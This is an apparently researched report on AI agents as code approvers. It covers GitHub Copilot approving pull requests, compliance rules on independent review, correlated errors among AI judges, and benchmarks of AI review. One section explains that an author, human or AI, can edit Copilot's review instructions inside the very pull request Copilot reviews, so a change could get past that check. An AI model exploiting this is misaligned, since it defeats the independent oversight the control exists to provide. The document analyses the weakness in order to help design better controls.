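GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, includes a "cloud agent" that can carry out a coding task and open a pull request by itself. The person who assigned the task can approve the result, but GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns that this approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* gives the reason, which is to ensure "an independent review before merge". (Microsoft owns GitHub.)

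This rule works because GitHub records who gave Copilot the task. If the engineer instead runs an agent on her laptop and submits its work under her own name, GitHub lists her as the author, so she can't approve the pull request either. But if her company gives another agent its own account, GitHub would presumably treat the two accounts as unrelated and count her approval, unless the company tells GitHub who instructed the agent.

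Since 1 September 2026, companies using GitHub have been able to let Copilot, rather than a person, act as the other reviewer. Copilot's approval can count toward the number required, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, so a company could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to the files that describe its databases. Copilot's approval lapses if someone adds new code afterward.

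Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including its own cloud agent. Neither announcement mentions an exception that would stop Copilot from approving its own agent's work. With both features on and one required approval, Copilot's agent could apparently write a change that deletes a database and Copilot's reviewer could approve it, even though GitHub wouldn't count the engineer who asked for the change as an independent approver.

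An AI approver might still offer some protection against a dishonest engineer if she can't control it. If a separate security team sets Copilot's instructions, Copilot might object when she tries to delete a database that customers need. However, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. This lets people test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets an author, whether human or AI, edit Copilot's instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. A company that counts Copilot's approvals should at least exclude those instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve.

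Copilot can also influence human approvers when its own approvals are turned off, because every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. A colleague who reads "ready to approve" before opening the change may be swayed by it, just as a nurse double-checking a dose may be swayed if her partner has already told her the amount.

Using more AI reviewers may catch more bugs, but it doesn't add a human reviewer. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that Copilot now runs several AI reviewers on each change and combines their findings into one review.

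### Can a model be an "individual"?

NIST's dual-authorisation controls call for two "individuals", and PCI DSS requires manual code reviews to be done by an individual other than the author. In ordinary English an individual is a person, and the rest of the NIST catalogue supports that reading. Its control on identifying users distinguishes them from the "processes" that act on their behalf. An agent that works with an engineer's permissions fits the description of such a process well, so it would be odd to count it as a second individual. But neither NIST nor the PCI Security Standards Council appears to have ruled on AI models.

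Under PCI DSS, companies have the simpler option of classing an AI reviewer as an automated tool and using the exemption for automated review. Someone would still have to authorise the change.

SOC 2 doesn't specify how many people must approve a change, so whether Copilot can be the second person depends on how the company has described its own control. If the company promised approval by "an engineer other than the author", each change that only Copilot approved is a deviation for the auditors to report or explain. If it promised "an approved review", Copilot's approval may be enough. The same applies to a listed company's controls over the software that produces its accounts. This is a good reason to talk to someone outside the development team before turning the feature on, as KIberblick's German trade article *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* (2026) advises.

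Auditors would also have trouble deciding how to test an AI approver. Software that passes a test usually behaves the same way until someone changes it, but Help Net Security notes that separate runs of the same model can find different bugs. An auditor who sees the model catch a planted error once can't assume that it would catch the same error again.

The EU rule for financial firms raises a different difficulty because it separates "functions" rather than individuals. A bank might argue that an AI reviewer run by its security department is independent of the engineers who request changes. That argument would be weaker if the engineers could edit the reviewer's instructions.

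Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act avoids the ambiguity by requiring checks by "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system matching a face in a crowd to a name on a watchlist. Whoever uses the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's own match doesn't count as one of the two checks. The requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

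The act's introductory text adds that the person operating the system may be one of the two, and that an automatic record of the separate verifications may be enough. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed it to 2 December 2027. The article doesn't cover production changes, but it shows how a rule can exclude AI approvers.

### Companies that require human review and companies that forbid it

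Newman and colleagues describe a dispute between organisations with opposite policies on human code review. Guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer-run free operating system, require human review of every pull request. StrongDM, which sells access-control software, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". OpenAI has also built a system in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement.

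The main argument for dropping human review is speed. Agents write code faster than people can read it, so a company that requires a person to read everything gets little benefit from them. At one mid-sized company, managers ordered staff to double their output with AI, the review load rose to match, and AI largely replaced human reviewers. The engineers there may have had little choice. A human approver who can't keep up may also give the company a false sense of security, which is a reasonable argument for replacing that person with a check that someone has tested.

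OWASP and Debian cite security and the need for human responsibility. A company can question or dismiss an employee who approves something harmful, but it can only reconfigure or replace a model. Newman and colleagues also cite research by Alami and others, who found that AI review tools weaken the accountability colleagues share when they review one another's work.

GitHub has also argued that human reviewers know things AI agents don't. In a May 2026 guide, described in @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), the company recommended AI review as a filter before human review, not as a replacement for it. It pointed out that agents don't know a system's past incidents or the operating constraints that nobody has written into the code. A billing program that reads from the old database on the last day of the month is one such constraint. Less than four months later, GitHub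 let companies count Copilot's approval, though they can still require a human one as well.

The argument about knowledge is persuasive only if the human approver knows more than the agent. A colleague who has never worked on billing might know less than an agent that can search the connection logs, and companies can write down more of what their staff know. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on who is better at finding errors, because even with a very accurate AI reviewer, the engineer is still the only person who decided to delete the database.

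As a compromise, some developers propose that people review only selected concerns, and this may already be happening. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of the developers who answered said they now put more effort into verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. If an AI reviewer catches most of the agent's slips, a human approver's time is probably best spent checking whether the request was sensible, but the approver can judge that independently only if someone else made the request.

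## Do separate checkers make separate mistakes?

Two checkers who never communicate still tend to miss many of the same errors, because some errors are hard for almost everyone to see. A second check usually catches some errors the first missed, but fewer than you would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people or AI models solve the same problems separately and researchers compare their mistakes.

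### Programs that vote

Software engineers faced this question long before AI agents. In 1978 Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer, so if one of three versions gives a wrong answer, the result still comes from the other two.

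If each of the three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million. That makes the majority vote over 300 times more reliable than a single version. Some supporters concluded that the individual versions didn't need to be especially good, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

Some systems used two versions of a program and stopped if they gave different outputs, which is closer to a two-person rule. The Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two programs that controlled the flaps and slats on its wings, and disconnected the system if they differed too much. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs gave different outputs.

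*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two American universities wrote a program that had to check radar data against 15 conditions and decide whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

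Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The researchers' figures imply that independent programs would have done so on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them too, although it failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall.

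Some of the students misunderstood the same geometry. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the angle between the other two is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one student handled only one of these cases. The student with the most professional experience of such systems made several mistakes that others also made.

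The experiment used short programs, mostly inexperienced programmers and a single problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracy. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and suggested that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared failures.

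### Why people who never meet make the same mistake

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how failures can coincide without any contact between programmers. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of programmers whose program would get it wrong. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

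chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the chance that both fail would be just the square of the average chance of failure. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The same formula applies to reviewers. Suppose half of all errors are easy to spot, so that only 10% of reviewers miss each one, and half are hard, so that 50% miss each one. The average reviewer misses 30%. Two reviewers both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% of all errors, rather than the 9% you would get by multiplying 30% by 30%. This can happen even if the reviewers didn't learn from the same out-of-date diagram.

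If 60% of programmers get a particular input wrong, adding voters makes a majority vote more likely to give the wrong answer. A two-person rule avoids this problem because a single objection blocks the change.

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the programmers come from one population and find the same things hard. A reviewer from the billing team may have trouble with different errors than the engineer's teammates do. If so, the engineer and that reviewer could do better together than the formula predicts. The same possibility is the main reason to hope that AI models from different companies would check each other well.

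### The same experiment with AI agents

Developers largely limited N-version programming to safety-critical systems because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the idea again.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 tests like those in the original study. Of these 48, 27 never failed on another million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The 17 programs written in Rust had 419 joint failures, compared with about five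 expected.

Changing the programming language often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was again geometric. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The researchers attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but this one looks like a misunderstanding of geometry, as in 1986.

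Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group failed 131 times. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

The improvement in the average is exaggerated by one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting protects well against one unusually bad program, but much less against a mistake that several programs share. The worst groups failed 419 times, about as often as a typical faulty program, presumably because at least two of their three members made the same mistake about circles.

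*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a broader study, in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. On average, 66% of the pairs of solutions to a problem failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. The figure rose to 72% for edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

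A vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced, and the share fell to 24% when all five solutions came from the same model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution hardly changed where it failed. The researchers' test for independence assumes that all ordinary tests of a problem are equally hard, so some of the overlap is Eckhardt and Lee's effect, which isn't specific to AI. Most of the models were small or are now old.

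### How much is a second checker worth?

The correlation *r* between two checkers' misses is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. If each of them misses a share *q* of errors, the share that both miss is

*q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*)

With *q* at 30% and *r* at 0.39, a value measured in a panel of AI models, the result is

0.09 + 0.39 × 0.21 ≈ 0.17

So 17% of errors get past both checkers, compared with 9% if the checkers missed errors independently and 30% if there were only one checker. In the earlier example of the out-of-date diagram, 20% got past both, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 between the checkers' misses.

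Another formula gives the effective number of reviewers, which is how many fully independent reviewers would provide as much information as a group of *k* whose errors are correlated:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

As a group grows, its effective number approaches 1/*r*. If the correlation is 0.39, even a thousand reviewers provide less information than three independent ones. For a pair of reviewers who each miss 30% of errors, the two formulas give:

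| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Effective number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 2.0 |
| 0.21 | 13% | 1.7 |
| 0.39 | 17% | 1.4 |
| 0.56 | 21% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.0 |

### Panels of AI judges

The correlations of 0.21, 0.39 and 0.56 come from studies of AI judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers. Developers often combine several judges, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes.

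Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

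All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

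Kohli also checked whether the models were just failing on questions that people found difficult. Disagreement among people explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or about 14% with a finer measure. This is some reason to think that a human reviewer would catch errors that a group of models all miss. By the same formula, human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's three sets of questions, presumably in groups of similar size. But the comparison favored people, because their majority defined the right answer. Where all nine models disagreed with most people, the models may sometimes have had a reasonable interpretation.

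Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation, 0.21, in a panel of ten judges that had to pick the better of two responses. The judges were five freely downloadable models, each used with two sets of instructions, and their effective number was about 3.5. They were right only 63% of the time on a subset of the questions, and weak judges may make more random errors, which tend not to coincide.

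Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. By the formula, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key, because good judges would all be marked wrong on those questions.

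A company might therefore do better to pair a strong model with a weaker but less similar one. If two checkers miss different shares of errors, *q*₁ and *q*₂, the share that both miss is

*q*₁*q*₂ + *r* × √[*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) × *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)]

If two strong models each miss 8% of errors, and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.56, about 4.8% of errors get past both. The smaller models in Hossain and colleagues' study were wrong about 34% of the time when they compared responses directly, but the correlation between their errors and the strong models' was only 0.07. If one of these replaced the second strong model, about 3.6% of errors would get past both. The smaller model would therefore catch more of the strong model's misses than another strong model would, even though it is a much worse judge. Its drawback is false alarms. If it also objected to a third of the good changes, engineers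 would soon start to ignore it.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, because a less diverse panel can do better if its members are more accurate. When they added the smaller models to a panel of strong ones, the resulting eleven judges had an effective number of 3.8 and were right 91.5% of the time. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok had an effective number of 1.4 but was right 93.3% of the time.

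Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examines 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably converge on them too. But more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

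This is a problem for controls such as ISE-T, which compare two people's results and can't detect a mistake that both have made.

A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, with no explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

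### From judges to approvers

The programs and judges in these experiments produced their answers without seeing anyone else's, whereas someone approving a production change normally sees the author's solution. An approver may accept the author's reasoning along with its mistake, as a nurse may when her colleague tells her the dose, and that would make their mistakes more correlated. But it can also be easier to find a flaw in a finished change than to write the change correctly. Experiments in which one model reviews another's code test this more directly than votes do.

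Weak checkers also do less harm under two-person approval than in a majority vote. In Kohli's panel, weaker judges could outvote the best one, whereas an approver can't override a colleague's objection. Adding an approver therefore shouldn't let more errors through unless the others start to rely on the extra check and read less carefully.

Unlike most benchmark questions, a production change often doesn't contain all the information needed to judge it. No reviewer who reads only the pull request will discover the billing program, so in Eckhardt and Lee's terms θ is 1 for that error. Citibank's Revlon payment was a similar case.

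The correlation also depends on the mix of errors, so a company can't apply a benchmark figure to its own changes. Two reviewers may miss typing mistakes almost independently but miss all the same hidden dependencies.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in systems that must almost never fail, such as aircraft controls. Approvers presumably miss errors far more often than such systems fail, so a company could measure how often two approvers miss the same errors.

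A company adding a second AI reviewer may gain more by giving it different information than by buying it from a different supplier. The first model could read the pull request as usual. The second could receive only the database's name and connection logs, and list every program that has used the database in the past 35 days. The second model could then find the billing program even if it came from the same supplier as the first, or was the same model.

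## How much does an AI reviewer catch in another AI's work?

In tests published in 2026, AI reviewers caught between less than a tenth and nearly nine-tenths of the known faults in the code they read. The rate depended on the reviewing model, how well hidden the faults were and how many false alarms the researchers tolerated. A reviewer from a different company sometimes helped, but the tests can't show whether it helped because it was a different model or because it was a better one. None of the tests covered infrastructure changes.

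### Four ways to share a blind spot

Suppose the engineer tells an agent to delete the old customer database and mentions that nothing uses it any more. The agent opens a pull request, and an AI model reviews it. The reviewer might miss the billing program because it shares any of four things with the author:

- **Conversation.** The reviewer has read the engineer's remark and the agent's reasoning, and treats both as settled.
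- **Model.** Both learned from the same data, so neither thinks of looking for a program that runs once a month.
- **Requirements.** The ticket says to delete the unused database, and the reviewer only checks whether the change does that.
- **Evidence.** Both rely on the out-of-date diagram that leaves out the billing program.

The usual remedies each deal with only some of these:

| What they share | Does a new session remove it? | Does another vendor's model? | Does running tests? |
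|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | Yes, if it sees only the change | No |
| Model | No | Yes, though the two may have learned from similar data | Partly, because a test result doesn't depend on a model's judgement |
| Requirements | No | No | No, if the tests come from the same requirements |
| Evidence | No | No | Yes, if the tests exercise the fault |

Tests would reveal the billing program only if someone ran the month-end billing on a copy of the system without the old database.

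An AI reviewer usually comes from the same product as the AI that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI had also reviewed, in public data up to April 2026. In about 84% of them, the product that wrote the code also did some or all of the AI reviewing. Products don't seem to review their own work more leniently. Of the four that reviewed both their own agents' pull requests and other agents', three left 58% to 65% more comments on their own, on average, though the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty. The researchers couldn't tell whether the AI that wrote the code and the AI that reviewed it missed the same faults, because public records don't show which model a product used or which faults the code contained.

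### Claude and GPT review each other

In July, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 review each other's code for *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer then read the problem and the draft, without running any code, and returned a final program. The researchers ran hidden tests on both the draft and the final program.

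| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Final programs that passed | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

A fix is a failing draft that passed after review, and a regression is a passing draft that failed after review. In one regression, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method that kept numbers in a sorted list with a different one that failed. At least one fix took no insight, since Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test program from reading the draft.

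A reviewer's ability seems to matter more than whether it is a different model from the writer. Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed three of Claude's ten failing drafts. Claude, which was much better at programming on its own, fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing drafts, while GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of them itself. Xiang and colleagues cite an earlier study that similarly found that repairing code helped most when the repairer was a stronger model than the writer.

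The evidence for this is thin, however. Ten failing drafts are too few to show much about either reviewer, and a difference of five fixes could be chance. The researchers tested only one pair of models and acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of who reviews whom from the gap in the models' ability. For a team that only wants correct code, Claude alone was better and cheaper than any combination that included GPT-5.5. It passed 91.4% of tasks at about $0.23 each, whereas a GPT-5.5 draft with a Claude review cost about $0.44.

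The reviewer in this experiment also had more power than an approver, who can only accept or refuse a change. It had to return a program every time, so it could replace good code with bad. If GPT-5.5 had been an approver, its 13 regressions would presumably have been false alarms, which waste time but don't break anything directly. Its false-alarm rate on Claude's 106 working drafts would then be at least 12%. The rate could be higher because the study doesn't count how often a reviewer needlessly rewrote a working program into another working one.

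### Two reviews by one model, or one each by two?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) compared pairs of AI reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each, 150 in all. One Claude review in a fresh session and one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews in separate fresh sessions found 64 (42.7%).

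The gain from pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The GPT-5.4 review alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the pieces for which both results exist, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed some of the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, the mixed pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85.

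Moving the review to a new session did not significantly improve it on its own. Song scored each arrangement on a scale that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the work. Reviewing a second time in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%, significantly worse than in a fresh session.

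The study has serious weaknesses. It has a single author and no formal peer review. The original output of most of the Claude reviews is missing, leaving only files that another AI session wrote. Song left out one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and treats the rest as unverified. The scoring program compared the reviews with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings.

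The result also depends on which runs are compared, because Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three fresh-session runs. Depending on the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of errors and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. A mixed pair seems worth trying, but these figures are a poor guide to how many more errors it would catch.

### Faults that the requirements don't settle

Using a reviewer model from a different vendor doesn't help if the requirements are incomplete. In the November preprint *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) studied 110 short programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed each program along with its description and the visible tests. In a single reading, it flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs. When it read each program eight times and any serious objection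 counted, it flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs, but also 16.0% of correct ones. These faults were unusually hard to catch, since they had already survived one set of tests.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did only slightly better. It caught 32.7% of the faulty programs in four readings and objected to 10.7% of the correct ones. One reason may be that many of the faults were impossible to recognise. The first three groups of auditors all missed 57 faulty programs, and two AI raters agreed that in 44 of these cases the description didn't make clear what the hidden test expected. A similar problem would arise if a ticket told an agent to delete inactive customers without defining "inactive". The author and reviewer could both misread it in the same way, and only someone who knew what the company wanted could correct them.

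Changing the reviewer's instructions helped it catch more faulty programs. Dong added a sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover. On a subset of 56 faulty programs, the number it flagged in one reading rose from 10 to 25. The share of correct programs it objected to also rose by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance.

Dong's second experiment, on shared evidence, used 74 faulty reports of scientific calculations, each with a log and a results file. A simple program that traced every number to its source caught all 49 cases in which the documents contradicted one another, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in every document. A similar check at Atlassian would have found that the script's identifiers matched the requesting team's list, although the whole list was wrong.

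The AI auditor caught 23 of these 25, usually by working out the right answer from the code. Rerunning the calculation also provides new evidence, but it missed four faults that were too small for the comparison to detect. The auditor also objected to 12 of the 74 reports labeled correct, but eight of those objections identified real defects that the experiment had introduced by accident. A measured false-alarm rate can therefore be too high if the "correct" examples contain mistakes.

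Claude, working as an agent under Dong's direction, designed, ran and wrote up these studies, and AI models did all the rating. GPT-6 Astra, a model from another vendor, checked the reports, but it was also one of the auditors being tested.

### Bugs from real projects

In October, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more realistic changes. It used 1,000 pull requests, each with a bug that people later confirmed, from 98 open-source projects. The AI reviewers could explore the project's files but weren't told that there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its five most important comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Song's and Xiang's results, which came from older models, may therefore be a poor guide to how current models perform.

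The researchers report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and Claude together would catch 82.1%. The 50% reflects how the researchers chose the bugs, not how skilled the reviewers were. They deliberately took half from problems that human reviewers had caught before the merge and half from problems that people had found only afterwards. Claude found 64.2% of the second half, which is the more useful figure because those bugs had got past the original review.

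Adding up two separate lists of bugs also assumes that people review as well when an AI reviews alongside them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor problems but did not help them find more of the serious ones.

Success fell by up to 25.5% when the AI reviewers were tested on 800 more pull requests from two large private repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained just a fifth of the drop in success. The reviewers also did worse on large changes and were sometimes misled by pull request descriptions or code comments, which is another example of the shared evidence problem. Many of the changes date from before AI agents wrote code, so the study measures AI review in general, not specifically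 review of AI-written code.

In November, another benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), reported much lower rates. The best reviewer it tested found about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The two studies used different bugs, models and scoring rules, so you can't safely apply either study's rates to another company's code.

### False alarms

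Yang's benchmark counts the bugs found but not the false alarms. A reviewer can find more bugs by objecting more often, but *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026) found that reviewers designed to find every hidden problem can produce many false alarms.

*OpenCodeReview* (August 2026), a paper that presents its own review tool, measured what share of an AI reviewer's comments matched known problems and what share of the known problems the reviewer found. When the coding agent Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.6, only 7% to 8% of its comments matched a known problem. With Opus 4.8, 16% matched, but the agent found just 13% of the known problems. The paper's own tool did better, with 25% to 38% of its comments matching, though it found only 12% to 20% of the problems. Some of the unmatched comments may have correctly identified problems that nobody had listed.

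False alarms matter more when most changes are good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and an AI approver has the rates Dong measured for eight readings. It would block 30 of the faulty changes and 144 of the 900 good ones, so about five out of six of its objections would be wrong.

The wording of the task can also cause false alarms. In a third experiment, Dong's auditor reviewed single steps of longer scientific programs. When its instructions began with the whole problem, it objected to 68.7% of the correct steps, sometimes because one step didn't solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step instead, it objected to 36.0% of the correct steps, but it caught 72.8% of the faulty ones, down from 87.7%. An AI reviewer could raise similar false alarms about a pull request that completes only part of a ticket.

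Using another vendor's model as the reviewer can add false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false findings by GPT and Gemini models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Of these, 136 were findings that a feature or tool didn't exist, when it apparently did. The classification relied on keywords, so the numbers are rough.

### What developers do with AI reviews

Records of real pull requests show how developers respond to AI reviewers, but not whether the reviewers are right. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, July 2026) examined 54,713 AI comments on GitHub. People marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's. However, a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code.

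Some unresolved comments were still useful. The researchers read 470 that had replies. Developers had accepted the advice in 114 cases, rejected it as incorrect in 67, and explained in 112 that the code was deliberately written that way. Most unresolved comments had no reply, so nobody knows how many were false alarms.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, April 2026) tracked the outcomes of AI-written pull requests after review. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI tools had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. They closed 34.9% of the first group without merging them, compared with 21.6% of the second.

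The researchers blame noisy reviews for the low merge rate of pull requests that only AI had reviewed. In 60% of the abandoned ones, fewer than a third of the comments contained keywords for an important problem. But the researchers didn't do the same count for merged pull requests, so the comments there may have been just as noisy. People may also choose to review the changes they already want. And a low merge rate isn't necessarily bad, since a good reviewer should stop bad changes. None of the AI tools in this data gave a formal approval, so the figures don't show how well AI approvers work.

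### No tests on infrastructure changes

The studies here give no catch rate or false-alarm rate for infrastructure or deployment changes. Xiang's problems were self-contained Python programs, and Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for code that is mostly configuration. The closest example to an infrastructure change is one of Song's tutorials, which covers Docker Compose, a tool for running several programs together.

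An AI reviewer would probably find it hard to catch the problem with deleting the old database. The change is small, which helps, but the fault isn't visible in the changed lines, and according to the pull request's description, nothing uses the database. Yang's reviewers did worse on bugs that weren't visible in the change, even though they could search the whole project.

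## What happens to human review when agents write most changes?

People review and comment on a smaller share of the changes, and AI tools do much of the reviewing. The most detailed evidence comes from one software company, where pull requests tripled in about a year. Studies of open-source projects also suggest that people give each change less attention, but the findings differ on whether agents' changes get less than those written by people.

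### Three times the changes, half as many more reviewers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers twelve months to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the results, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month, when the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

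The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without any written comment stayed at about half.

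These percentages understate the change because the total was growing so fast. If they cover roughly the same periods as the growth in volume, every 100 pull requests in early 2025 had become 310 by April 2026:

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
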